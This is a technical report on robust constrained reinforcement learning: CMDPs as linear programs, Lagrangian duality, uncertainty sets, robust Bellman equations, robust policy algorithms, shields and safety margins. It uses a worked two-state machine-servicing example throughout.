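# Robust constrained reinforcement learning: safety margins, convex relaxations and the limits of offline robustness

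## Constrained decision problems and how their models go wrong

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act to maximize the total of a numerical reward over time. Constrained reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some other total, such as accidents, energy use or wear, within a limit.

The agent usually learns with a model of its environment, either a simulator or an estimate from past records, and satisfies the limit in that model. If the real environment behaves differently, the agent may violate the limit. Robust constrained reinforcement learning tries to guarantee that the limit still holds when the model is wrong by up to a stated amount. Understanding what can go wrong requires the mathematical model of the decision problem itself, which is much older than the machine learning built on it.

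### States, actions and discounted totals

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a probability P(s, a, s′) that the next state is s′, and a distribution p₀ over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, which may depend on the entire history so far. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, though it may still choose actions at random.

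Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, scores a policy by its expected discounted reward:

V(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less. 1 − γ can also represent the probability that the process ends at any given step.

A machine has two states, working and in service. It starts in the working state and earns 1 per step while working and nothing while in service. At each working step, the policy attempts a service visit with probability x. The attempt succeeds with probability u, in which case the machine spends the next step in service and then returns to work. If the attempt fails, the machine keeps working. The discount factor is 0.5.

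The structure comes from a two-state problem that Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) built as a counterexample about duality in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. The service story and the limit introduced below are adaptations, and the numbers for the machine were calculated for this report rather than taken from the paper.

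Write R for the expected discounted reward from the working state. A machine in service earns nothing now and is back at work one step later, so its value is R/2. A working machine earns 1 and then, with probability xu, moves into service:

R = 1 + ½ [ (1 − xu) R + xu · R/2 ]

Collecting the terms in R gives R(½ + ¼xu) = 1, and so

R = 4 / (2 + xu).

Write G for the expected discounted number of steps in service. A working step contributes none. A service step contributes 1, with G/2 to follow:

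G = ½ [ (1 − xu) G + xu (1 + G/2) ]

This gives G(½ + ¼xu) = ½xu, and so

G = 2xu / (2 + xu).

The two totals always add up to 2, because the machine is in exactly one of the two states at every step and 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Each unit of service therefore reduces the reward by exactly one unit, so an agent that maximizes only reward will never service the machine.

### The constrained problem as a linear program

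A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with at least one further quantity to total up and a limit on that total. With a single utility g, the problem is to choose π so as to

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_g(π) ≥ b,

where V_r and V_g are the expected discounted totals of reward and utility. Some authors write the constraint the other way round. In Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a software library and benchmark for robust learning algorithms, a cost has to stay within a budget d, whereas Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, require a utility to reach at least b. Reversing the sign turns one into the other. For the machine the utility is service, and the limit is G ≥ 1/9. (Ma and colleagues set their threshold at 1 in their numerical illustration, but with the range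 of success probabilities they allow, G cannot exceed 6/11 whatever the policy does.)

The limit applies to an average over many possible runs, so a single run in which every service attempt fails does not violate it.

As a function of the policy, V is awkward. Even in the machine, R is a curved function of x, and in larger problems the probabilities chosen in different states multiply one another. The standard way out is to change variables. The occupancy measure μ of a policy records how often, in expectation and with discounting, the policy visits each state and action:

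μ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The discounted reward and the discounted utility are both linear in μ. The reward is the sum of μ(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, and the utility is the same sum with g in place of r.

Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, of course. The visits have to balance. The time spent in a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it from everywhere else:

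Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s, a, s′) μ(s, a), for every state s′.

These flow constraints are necessary and also sufficient, as *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) points out: any non-negative μ that satisfies them belongs to some policy. To recover that policy, divide μ(s, a) by the total for state s, which gives the probability of choosing a there. So the CMDP is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, for which fast and reliable solvers have existed for decades:

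- maximise Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a)
- subject to the flow constraints and μ ≥ 0
- and Σ μ(s, a) g(s, a) ≥ b.

For the machine, let m be the discounted number of working steps without a service attempt, n the discounted number with one, and z the discounted number of steps in service. Suppose the best available estimate of u is 0.5. The flow constraint for the service state is then z = ½ · ½ · n = n/4, and the three numbers add up to 2. The objective is m + n = 2 − n/4, so the best plan makes n as small as the limit allows. The limit requires n/4 ≥ 1/9, so n = 4/9, z = 1/9 and m = 13/9. Dividing n by m + n gives x = 4/17. This plan earns 17/9, or about 1.89, and meets the service limit exactly.

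The optimal policy here is randomised, as is typical of CMDPs. In an ordinary MDP some deterministic policy is always optimal, because the corners of the set of occupancy measures correspond to deterministic policies and a linear program always has an optimum at a corner. A limit cuts off part of that set and creates new corners, which correspond to randomised policies. Of the machine's two relevant deterministic policies, one never attempts service and breaks the limit, while the other attempts it at every working step and earns only 8/5.

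### The Lagrangian and Slater's condition

Many learning algorithms do not solve the linear program directly. They put a price λ ≥ 0 on the constraint and work with the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ (V_g(π) − b).

For a fixed λ, maximising L over policies means solving an ordinary unconstrained MDP with reward r + λg, so any standard method applies. The algorithm then raises λ if the policy violates the constraint and lowers it if the policy satisfies the constraint with slack. Methods of this kind are called primal-dual.

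Whether this works depends on the dual problem, which is to find the λ that minimizes the maximum of L over policies. The dual value is never lower than the constrained optimum, because the extra term is never negative for a policy that meets the limit. The difference between the two values is the duality gap, and strong duality holds when the gap is zero.

Strong duality for a finite CMDP does not require Slater's condition, which is that some policy satisfies the constraint strictly. The problem is a linear program, and linear programming duality does not depend on Slater's condition, as *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) remarks in a related setting. Textbooks usually include the condition when they state the result, as does *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023), which credits Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs.

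What Slater's condition does buy is a bound on the price. Suppose the safest policy beats the limit by a slack ξ > 0. At the optimal price λ*, the maximum of L equals the constrained optimum V*, and L for the safest policy cannot exceed that maximum. So V_safe + λ*ξ ≤ V*, where V_safe is the reward of the safest policy, and therefore

λ* ≤ (V* − V_safe) / ξ.

If the slack is tiny, the Lagrange multiplier can be very large, and an algorithm that approaches it in small steps will take a long time. In the machine with u = 0.5, the safest plan is x = 1, which delivers service of 2/5 and has slack 2/5 − 1/9 = 13/45. The bound on the multiplier is then (17/9 − 8/5) ÷ 13/45 = 1. The optimal multiplier equals this bound, since it is the reward lost per unit of service gained, which is also 1.

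Even in this benign case, the correct multiplier gives the optimal value but does not identify the optimal policy, x = 4/17. At λ = 1, one unit of reward and one unit of service count the same, so the machine's Lagrangian equals 17/9 for every x. An algorithm has to find the policy another way, for instance by averaging over its iterations or by adding a term that breaks the tie.

All of this assumes that P is known. If P may vary, the condition needs restating. Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the same positive slack is achievable under every model they consider, though possibly by a different policy for each. They call this slightly more restrictive than the usual condition. The machine satisfies it. If u were 0.25, x = 1 would still deliver 2/9, but the slack would shrink from 13/45 to 1/9.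 Strong duality is a separate matter, and Ma and colleagues show that it can fail when reward and constraint are each evaluated under their own worst model.

### What a wrong model does to a good plan

Suppose the operator estimated u from a log of sixteen service attempts, eight of which succeeded. The estimate is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.125, and two standard errors on either side give a range from 0.25 to 0.75. The nominal model is the single estimate around which such a range is built.

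Grand-Clément observes that the natural approach, averaging the observed transitions and planning as if the average were correct, guarantees nothing about performance under other transition probabilities, even nearby ones. A policy's value depends on those probabilities through the inverse of a matrix, so errors in estimating them affect the value in a complicated way. More data would reduce these errors, but not those caused by a simulator that leaves out some of the physics or by equipment that ages after the log ends, an example Ma and colleagues give.

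Here is what the nominal plan x = 4/17 delivers at three values of u.

| True success probability u | Reward | Service | Limit of 1/9 (0.111) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 68/35 ≈ 1.943 | 2/35 ≈ 0.057 | broken |
| 0.50 (nominal) | 17/9 ≈ 1.889 | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 | met exactly |
| 0.75 | 68/37 ≈ 1.838 | 6/37 ≈ 0.162 | met with room to spare |

At u = 0.25 the machine gets about half the service it needs. The range is wide, and a tighter estimate would make the shortfall smaller but not much less likely. The best plan under the nominal model meets the limit exactly, because any service beyond 1/9 reduces reward. The plan therefore breaks the limit if u is even slightly below 0.5. If the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, planning this way fails about half the time.

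The reward column shows that reward rises when the constraint fails, because a machine that misses its service spends more time working. An operator who watched only the earnings would miss the failure and conclude that the machine was doing slightly better than planned.

The success probability is a transition probability. Most work on robust constrained problems places the uncertainty in the transitions, but other parts of the model can also be wrong.

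The costs or utilities may be wrong. If a completed visit provides only 80% of the utility the model assumes, the nominal plan delivers 0.089 instead of 0.111, even though every transition is as predicted. In the linear program, this error changes the coefficients of one constraint and leaves the flow constraints unchanged.

The limit may be wrong. For example, the manual may be out of date and the machine may need 1/8. This changes a single number on the right-hand side of the constraint.

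The agent may also misread the state it is in. Suppose that on half the steps when the machine is working, the sensor shows "in service", and the controller makes no service attempts when it gets that reading. The effective attempt rate falls from 4/17 to 2/17 and service drops to 2/35, just as it did with u = 0.25. For this policy, the two faults have the same effect. In general, observation errors are harder to handle, because a policy cannot condition on a state that is not observed, and correcting the transition probabilities does not restore the missing information.

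Chen and colleagues sort disturbances in much the same way, into those that affect observations, actions, transitions, and reward or cost. They also include delays, and changes in how a scene looks or how its visual cues relate to the task. Their separate category for actions covers commands that are altered before they reach the motors. If the alteration is random and depends only on the current state and command, one can include it in the transition probabilities and the reward and cost functions.

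Uncertain transitions cause more trouble than uncertain costs or limits because P appears in the linear program's flow constraints. If P changes, the set of possible occupancy measures changes with it, and a μ that was feasible under the nominal model may not correspond to any policy under the true one. For this reason, Grand-Clément drops the occupancy measure for uncertain transitions but keeps it for uncertain rewards.

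### Uncertainty sets and rectangularity

An uncertainty set is the collection of models that the designer treats as possible. It usually contains every model within some distance of the nominal model P̂. A box contains every P whose entries each differ from those of P̂ by at most ε, and the designer can vary ε with the number of times each transition appears in the data. Other sets bound the total difference between two distributions, or their Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. For the machine, the set is the interval from 0.25 to 0.75, a box of radius 0.25 around the nominal value of 0.5.

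The shape of the set matters as well as its size. Suppose the machine could be new or worn, with success probabilities u₁ and u₂ respectively. If each probability can lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75 regardless of the other, the possible pairs fill a square, which is a rectangular set. If the same crew does all the work and the two probabilities are always equal, the pairs form only the diagonal of that square, which is not a rectangular set.

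An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state, so that the transitions out of one state don't restrict those out of another. It is (s, a)-rectangular, which is a stricter condition, if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair. If there were a choice of two contractors for the working machine, both slow in the same weeks, the set could be s-rectangular without being (s, a)-rectangular. The original machine is trivially (s, a)-rectangular because only one action in one state has an uncertain outcome.

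Researchers assume rectangularity mostly to make computation tractable. Grand-Clément proves that finding a fixed policy's worst performance over a general set of models is NP-hard, even when the set is a convex polytope. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The problem becomes tractable when the set is s-rectangular, because the worst model can then be treated as the choice of an imaginary opponent who picks the transition probabilities separately in each state. The opponent's problem is an ordinary MDP, which can be solved with the usual state-by-state recursions.

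The assumption cannot be weakened much. Grand-Clément shows that the natural robust version of the recursion gives the right value for every choice of reward, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular, up to taking its convex hull. These results concern a single total without constraints, but methods for the constrained problem use the same recursions to evaluate each total.

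Making the set rectangular adds unrealistic cases. The smallest rectangular set that contains the diagonal is the whole square, including the corner where the crew succeeds three times in four on new machines and only once in four on worn ones. A plan that must hold up over the whole set has to allow for that corner, even though nobody in the example believes in it.

### Two meanings of "offline"

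The word "offline" has two senses in this literature, and a method can be offline in one sense but not the other.

When "offline" describes data, it means the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. Chen and colleagues define offline reinforcement learning this way and say its central difficulties are limited coverage of the possible situations and over-optimistic value estimates for actions the data do not support. An operator with sixteen logged attempts and no permission to experiment is offline in this sense.

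Applied to planning, "offline" means that the policy is computed before deployment from a fixed model or set of models, which need not involve data. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* uses the heading "Offline CMDPs Optimization" for the plain linear program with all its parameters given. Ganguly and colleagues don't use the word, but their description of most existing robust methods for CMDPs fits it. They say these methods assume access to a nominal model and assume that the true environment lies within a bounded distance of it.

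Training in a simulator can be offline in one sense but not the other. An agent may collect data online, by interacting with a simulator for millions of steps, and then run in the real world with a frozen policy whose protection against error was all computed before deployment. Offline robustness refers to the stricter case, in which protection is computed in advance from fixed data and a fixed uncertainty set. For the machine, this means choosing x once, based on sixteen logged attempts and the range from 0.25 to 0.75, and not changing it afterwards.

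## Requiring the constraint to hold for every model in a set

The nominal plan for the machine fails because it depends on one number being right. A worst-case plan requires only that the true success probability lie between 0.25 and 0.75. A policy that meets the service limit for every probability in that range also meets it for the true one. The operator doesn't have to know which value is correct, how likely each value is, or what caused the error in the estimate.

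*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) lets the transition probabilities take a different value from the set at every time step. For (s, a)-rectangular sets, the worst such sequence uses the same probabilities throughout, so a policy that is safe for every fixed model in the set is also safe if the model changes within the set while the policy is running. For example, the limit would still hold if the machine wore from u = 0.7 down to u = 0.3.

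### The robust CMDP and the machine's worst-case plan

A robust CMDP judges each total under the model that makes that total smallest. The problem is to choose π so as to

maximise min_P V_r(π, P) subject to min_P V_g(π, P) ≥ b,

where both minima run over every P in the uncertainty set. If there are several constraints, Ma and colleagues give each one its own minimum. Different models can therefore be the worst for different totals.

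In the machine example, the worst model for service and the worst model for reward are at opposite ends of the range of u. Service, G = 2xu / (2 + xu), is lowest at u = 0.25, where attempts rarely succeed. Reward, R = 4 / (2 + xu), is lowest at u = 0.75, where attempts often succeed and keep taking the machine out of work.

Setting u = 0.25 turns the service limit into 2x / (8 + x) ≥ 1/9, or 18x ≥ 8 + x, so x must be at least 8/17. More attempts would reduce reward, so x = 8/17 is the robust plan. It attempts service twice as often as the nominal plan because the worst success probability is half the nominal one.

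| True success probability u | Reward | Service (limit 0.111) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17/9 ≈ 1.889 | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 |
| 0.50 (nominal) | 34/19 ≈ 1.789 | 4/19 ≈ 0.211 |
| 0.75 | 1.700 | 0.300 |

The worst-case reward is 1.7. If the estimate of 0.5 is correct, the robust plan earns 34/19, about 5% less than the nominal plan's 17/9, and delivers nearly twice the service the machine needs.

Checking the constraint at the wrong worst-case model can be worse than ignoring uncertainty. *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) formulates the robust CMDP with a single model for both the reward and constraint totals. That model can be the worst for reward or the worst for the constraint. If the operator picks the worst for reward, u = 0.75, and checks the limit there, the resulting plan is x = 8/51, or about 0.16. At u = 0.5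 this plan delivers service of only 0.075, so it breaks the limit even when the estimate is exactly right. At u = 0.25 it delivers 0.038, less than the nominal plan's 0.057.

### The robust Bellman equation

With one uncertain number, it is easy to find the worst model by inspection. Larger problems need a recursion. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it, as the equations for R and G did. The robust version for a fixed policy π and a rectangular set is

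V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + γ min_p Σ_s′ p(s′) V(s′) ],

where p runs over the distributions that the set allows for s and a. The ordinary equation is the same without the minimum.

Grand-Clément proves that the right-hand side is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two guesses for V multiplies the distance between them by at most γ. Applying it repeatedly therefore converges to the unique solution from any starting guess. At the machine's discount factor of 0.5, ten passes reduce the error about a thousandfold. He also shows that, for a fixed policy, a single model is worst from every starting state.

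A constrained problem needs one of these equations for each total. Adding a maximum over actions in each state gives the best robust policy for a single total, but it can't enforce a limit on another total. The limit applies to the whole run, and the action chosen in one state affects how much the other states must contribute, so constrained problems need their own algorithms.

The work in each pass lies in the inner minimum, which has a simple form for some sets. In a δ-contamination set, the nominal distribution p̂ determines the next state with probability 1 − δ, and with probability δ the next state can be anything. The worst case puts all of that δ on the state with the lowest value:

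(1 − δ) Σ p̂(s′) V(s′) + δ min V = Σ p̂(s′) V(s′) − δ [ Σ p̂(s′) V(s′) − min V ].

The first term on the right is the nominal backup, the expected value of the next state if the nominal model is correct. The second term is a penalty that grows with δ.

A norm ball gives a similar result. Suppose the absolute differences between p and p̂ may add up to at most α, which defines an L1 ball. The worst distribution takes probability α/2 away from the best next state and gives it to the worst, so the minimum is

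Σ p̂(s′) V(s′) − (α/2)(max V − min V).

If the best state has probability less than α/2, the remainder comes from the next best state, and so on. Bossens cites an algorithm that does this in time proportional to S log S for S states, roughly the time needed to sort them. For a Euclidean ball of radius ε that stays inside the set of valid distributions, the penalty is ε times the Euclidean length of V after subtracting its average. In every case the penalty is larger when the next states differ more in value, and errors in the transitions have no effect when the values are all equal.

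The machine's range from 0.25 to 0.75 is both a contamination set with δ = 0.5 and an L1 ball with α = 0.5, applied to the outcome of a service attempt. Under the robust plan, future service is worth 1.056 from the service state and 0.111 from the working state. The nominal backup after an attempt is 0.583. The worst case moves probability away from the service state, which gives a penalty of 0.25 × 0.944 = 0.236 and a robust backup of 0.347. For reward, the service state is worth 0.85 and the working state 1.7, so the worst case moves probability towards the service state and the penalty lowers the backup from 1.275 to 1.063.

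These sets differ in which transitions they allow. The contamination formula uses the lowest value of any state, even one that could never follow s in one step. A Kullback-Leibler ball around the nominal model, measured from p to p̂, excludes such jumps because its worst distribution only reweights the nominal probabilities, which leaves zeros at zero. Excluding them is more realistic if the nominal model is right about which transitions are impossible, but dangerous if it is wrong.

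### Algorithms for finding a robust policy

Russel, Benosman and Van Baar merged constrained and robust MDPs in *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020). Their algorithm, robust constrained policy gradient (RCPG), adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that appears to improve a Lagrangian. The pseudocode in the same researchers' follow-up, *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2021), shows how the worst case enters:

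1. Choose an action with the current policy.
2. Find the distribution in the uncertainty set that gives the lowest estimated value for the next state.
3. Sample the next state from that distribution and record the reward and the cost.
4. Update the policy and the value estimates as an ordinary learning algorithm would.

RCPG also adjusts the multiplier λ as it goes.

In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) studied simulated control tasks, motivated by physical systems that wear out or have badly calibrated sensors. Such tasks have too many states for a table of transition probabilities. According to Bossens, their solution is to run several simulators with different physical parameters for one step from the current state, and take the worst value and the worst constraint among them. This avoids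 computing a transition matrix, but the number of simulators has to stay small (Bossens gives four as an example), so they cover much less than a ball of models.

Both methods combine worst-case evaluation with ordinary policy improvement. Wang and colleagues object that this may not improve the policy, because the worst model depends on the policy and an update that treats it as fixed may not follow the gradient of the worst-case value. But if exactly one model minimizes a total, Danskin's theorem, a standard result about minima of smooth functions, implies that holding that model fixed gives the correct gradient of the minimized total. The theorem doesn't apply when the model minimizes reward but the update follows the gradient of the whole Lagrangian. As the policy changes, the model that is worst for reward also changes, and the update misses the effect of that change on the constraint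 total.

The robust primal-dual method of Wang and colleagues uses the gradient of each worst-case total. It repeats two updates:

- λ moves down by a step proportional to V_g − b. A small extra term pulls λ towards zero for stability, and the algorithm keeps λ between 0 and an upper bound Λ.
- The policy parameters move along ∇V_r + λ∇V_g.

Here V_r and V_g are worst-case values, each under its own worst model. In the theory, Λ is 2 / (ζ(1 − γ)), where ζ is the slack. The machine's slack is 1/9 at u = 0.25, so Λ is 36.

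The minimum in the contamination formula has no gradient at its corners, so Wang and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation. The learner cannot sample from the worst model, but it can still learn worst-case values because the formula requires only transitions from the nominal model and the lowest of the learner's current value estimates.

They prove that, after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴, at least one iterate is within 2ε of a stationary point, where neither update would change anything. A stationary point need not be the best policy. They also prove that the selected policy misses the limit by at most 2ε if the next update would leave λ strictly below Λ. They comment that the algorithm always returns a robustly feasible policy, but this omits the condition. A larger Λ makes the condition easier to meet but increases the number of steps.

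A primal-dual method can also break the limit during training, since λ rises only in response to violations. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, dropped the multiplier for this reason. They also wanted a method for continuous states, whereas the analysis by Wang and colleagues covers finite tables. Each iteration of their algorithm, robust constrained policy optimization (RCPO), has four steps:

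1. Find the worst model for reward under the current policy, by gradient descent over the set.
2. Improve reward under that model without letting the new policy differ from the current one by more than a Kullback-Leibler distance κ, the size of the trust region.
3. Find the worst model for utility under the current policy.
4. Move to the nearest policy that meets the limit according to a local estimate under that second model.

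Separating improvement from correction avoids a problem with earlier trust-region methods, which looked for a policy that was better than the current one, close to it and safe all at once. If the current policy was already unsafe, such a policy might not exist.

RCPO's bounds for each iteration are weaker than the phrase "reward improvement" suggests. Even if the current policy meets the limit, the next one can have a lower worst-case reward or fall short of the limit, but only by an amount that shrinks with √κ, plus an error ε from an imperfect search for the worst model. For the machine, the bound on the shortfall is at least 24√κ, so bringing it below 0.01 would require κ below about 2 × 10⁻⁷, a very small step. Actual steps may do far better than this bound, but the theorem doesn't establish the claim by Sun and colleagues that RCPO ensures constraint satisfaction throughout training.

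Bossens identified three weaknesses in RCPG. It is robust for the reward or the constraint but not for the combination it optimizes, it trains on the hardest models from the start, and its models can change abruptly. For example, if errors in the value estimates make one state look like the worst, the model immediately raises the probability of moving to that state from every state-action pair.

To fix the first weakness, his robust Lagrangian uses the model that minimizes reward minus λ times cost. The policy follows the gradient of this same quantity, as Danskin's theorem requires. In the machine, service is a utility rather than a cost, so the quantity is R + λG. Since R + G = 2, this equals 2 + (λ − 1)G, and the worst model is u = 0.75 when λ is below 1 and u = 0.25 when λ is above 1. The model the policy is protected against therefore depends on the current multiplier. This objective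 evaluates both totals under one model, so at the same λ it is less pessimistic than the one Wang and colleagues use, which adds two separate minima.

To address the other two weaknesses, Bossens replaces the sorted list with a learned adversary, a second policy that chooses next states. It starts as a copy of the nominal model and gradually learns to lower the Lagrangian, while a separate multiplier penalizes it for leaving the L1 ball. If the penalty were computed only on the states it visits, the adversary could steer towards states where it deviates little and leave the ball elsewhere, so Bossens computes the penalty's gradient on randomly chosen state-action pairs. He reports that the adversary stays within the ball in experiments, which doesn't prove that it always will.

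The mirror descent method of Bossens and Nitanda keeps the single Lagrangian and adds convergence rates. Each iteration multiplies the probability of every action by a factor that decreases exponentially with its estimated cost, then renormalizes. A matching procedure moves the transition model towards higher cost within the uncertainty set, and the method updates λ from the constraint values. With exact values, the distance from the optimum of the robust Lagrangian shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T iterations. When the algorithm estimates values from T samples, the rate is about 1/T^(1/3). Both rates are for convergence to a global optimum, whereas Wang and colleagues proved convergence only to a stationary point.

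A later section covers whether optimizing a robust Lagrangian solves the original problem. Rectified robust policy optimization (RRPO), by Ma and colleagues, avoids this question because it has no multiplier. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, by Ganguly, Panaganti and colleagues, bounds the number of iterations for another robust CMDP algorithm.

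### Blocking actions with a robust shield

A set of models can also restrict what the agent may do while it learns. A shield sits between the agent and the environment and blocks unsafe actions. Earlier shields generally needed exact transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from an uncertainty set instead.

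Their constraint requires the probability of ever violating a safety rule to stay at or below p, rather than limiting a discounted total. Any violation of the rule must show up after finitely many steps, as with "never enter a marked square". A requirement that the machine never go fifty steps without service would qualify, but its average service requirement doesn't.

The shield tracks a violation budget, which is the probability of violation that the agent may still incur and starts at p. The designer uses a robust Bellman equation to compute, for each state s, an upper bound β(s) on the probability of violation under the best policy and the worst model. At each step the agent chooses an action and assigns each possible next state s′ a budget of at least β(s′). The shield permits the choice only if the expected next budget under the worst model in the set is no more than the current budget.

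Suppose the current budget is 0.05. An action leads to a risky state, where β is 0.2, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and otherwise to a harmless state, where β is 0. In the worst case the action requires a budget of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which is more than the agent has. The agent can't take this action with certainty, but it may take it with probability up to 5/6 if the alternative carries no risk. A shield that used a point estimate of 0.2 for the probability of reaching the risky state would calculate a required budget of 0.04 and allow the action.

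Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys the shield is safe for every model in the set. They also prove, under some technical conditions, that for any safe policy there is one that obeys the shield and earns nearly as much, with the gap closing as β approaches its exact value. They contrast the shield with Lagrangian methods, which can't guarantee safety throughout training. The shield can guarantee this, but only after someone has collected data on the safety-relevant transitions. In the experiments, a simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair before the shielded learning began.

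### Choosing the size of the set

An objection to all these methods is that the size of the set is a guess. The guarantee no longer applies if the set is too small to include the true model, and there may be no policy that meets the limit if the set is too large. Some papers do simply pick a number. For example, Wang and colleagues set δ to 0.2 and 0.3 in their experiments.

When the uncertainty comes from limited data, the set can be chosen statistically instead of guessed. An exercise in Grand-Clément's notes gives the basic result for a set determined by a random sample. The policy achieves at least its worst-case value in the true model with at least the probability that the set contains that model, because the policy's value in any model in the set can't be below the minimum over the set. The same argument applies to a constraint, provided some policy satisfies it throughout the set.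 The guarantees for the reward and all the constraints hold together whenever the set contains the true model, so their joint probability is at least as high.

The size still depends on the statistical method, as the operator's log of eight successes in sixteen attempts shows. Bossens uses an L1 ball with radius

α(s, a) = √( (2 / n) ln(2^S · S · A / δ) ),

where n counts the visits to the pair, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is now the permitted chance of error. For the machine, with δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.85, and u could be anywhere from 0.075 to 0.925. No policy works for that set, since even an attempt at every working step needs u to be at least 2/17, or 0.118. The formula allows for errors in four state-action pairs, though only one is uncertain here. Counting only that pair narrows the range to between 0.13 and 0.87, and the operator must then attempt service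 on about 90% of working steps.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are based on the exact binomial distribution. At 95% confidence, the same sixteen attempts give a range from 0.247 to 0.753, close to the range used above, and x rises only from 0.471 to 0.477. Only the lower end matters for service, so the plan breaks the limit with probability at most 2.5% over repeated logs. With ten times as many attempts and the same success rate, the lower end would be about 0.42. If u = 0.5, the robust plan would then lose about 0.02 of reward, compared with about 0.10 with sixteen attempts.

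In larger problems, the permitted error has to be shared among all the uncertain transitions, which widens each interval. A Clopper-Pearson interval also can't prove that an unobserved transition is impossible, however much data there is, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the designer knows which transitions can occur or that every possible transition has some known minimum probability. In one version of their Pacman task, they had too few samples, and the sets were too wide for them to build a shield. The operator with the 0.075 to 0.925 range has the same problem, but finds this out before the machine runs.

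None of these intervals covers errors from ageing equipment or missing physics, which more data cannot correct. The designer has to choose the range for these errors from engineering knowledge, such as how much friction or wear is plausible, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that judgement.

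## Tightening the constraint by a safety margin

A safety margin is a cruder tool than a worst-case plan, which needs an uncertainty set and an algorithm that searches the set for every total. The designer keeps the nominal model but requires more utility than the original limit, so that the surplus can absorb the model's errors. With a margin m, the constraint V_g ≥ b becomes V_g ≥ b + m in the nominal model. A policy that satisfies this tighter constraint still meets the original limit if its true utility is at most m below its nominal utility.

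The hard part of tightening the constraint is choosing the margin m, because the tightened problem is an ordinary CMDP with a different constraint threshold. It is still a linear program, so strong duality holds. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) makes this point for its own version of the problem.

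### How large the margin must be

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds the difference between a policy's values in two models. Let V̂ be the policy's utility in the nominal model P̂ and V its utility in the true model P. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other and rearranging gives

V̂(s) − V(s) = γ Σₐ π(a|s) [ Σ_s′ (P̂ − P)(s, a, s′) V̂(s′) + Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) (V̂(s′) − V(s′)) ].

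The sum containing P̂ − P is the effect of one wrong prediction. The other sum is the original difference one step later. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly adds up the effects of wrong predictions at every step, with weights γ, γ², γ³, …, which sum to γ/(1 − γ).

As with the L1 ball, a wrong prediction changes the expected value of the next state by at most e times the range of V̂, where the total-variation error e is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. A sufficient margin is therefore

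m = γ/(1 − γ) × e × (max V̂ − min V̂),

where e is the largest error for any state and action.

For the machine, γ/(1 − γ) is 1, and e is 0.25 because u may differ from 0.5 by up to 0.25. Before choosing a policy, the operator knows only that discounted service lies between 0 and 2, so the range is at most 2. The margin is then 0.5, and the policy must deliver service of at least 0.611 in the nominal model. No policy can do this, because even attempting service at every working step delivers only 0.4.

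However, the robust plan, x = 8/17, is safe. It delivers 4/19 in the nominal model and 1/9 in the worst one, so a margin of 4/19 − 1/9 = 17/171, or about 0.099, is enough. If the operator raises the nominal requirement to 4/19, the linear program returns the robust plan.

The generic margin is five times larger than it needs to be. The exact loss under the worst model is

γ × (discounted number of attempts) × e × (difference in value between the two states) = ½ × 8/9 × ¼ × 17/19 = 17/171.

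The generic formula has 2 instead of 8/9, as if every step carried a risk of error, though only service attempts do. It also has 2 instead of 17/19, the actual difference in future service between the two states.

The real value range is easy to use because it depends only on the nominal model. For a plan with nominal service G, the range is 1 − G/2, so the requirement becomes G ≥ 1/9 + ¼(1 − G/2). The smallest G that satisfies this is 26/81. A plan with that G is feasible, but it gives up about twice as much reward as necessary.

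| How the operator sets the margin | Margin | Nominal service required | Attempt rate x | Reward if u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0.111 | 0.235 | 1.889 |
| Exact worst-case loss | 0.099 | 0.211 | 0.471 | 1.789 |
| Simulation lemma, real value range | 0.210 | 0.321 | 0.765 | 1.679 |
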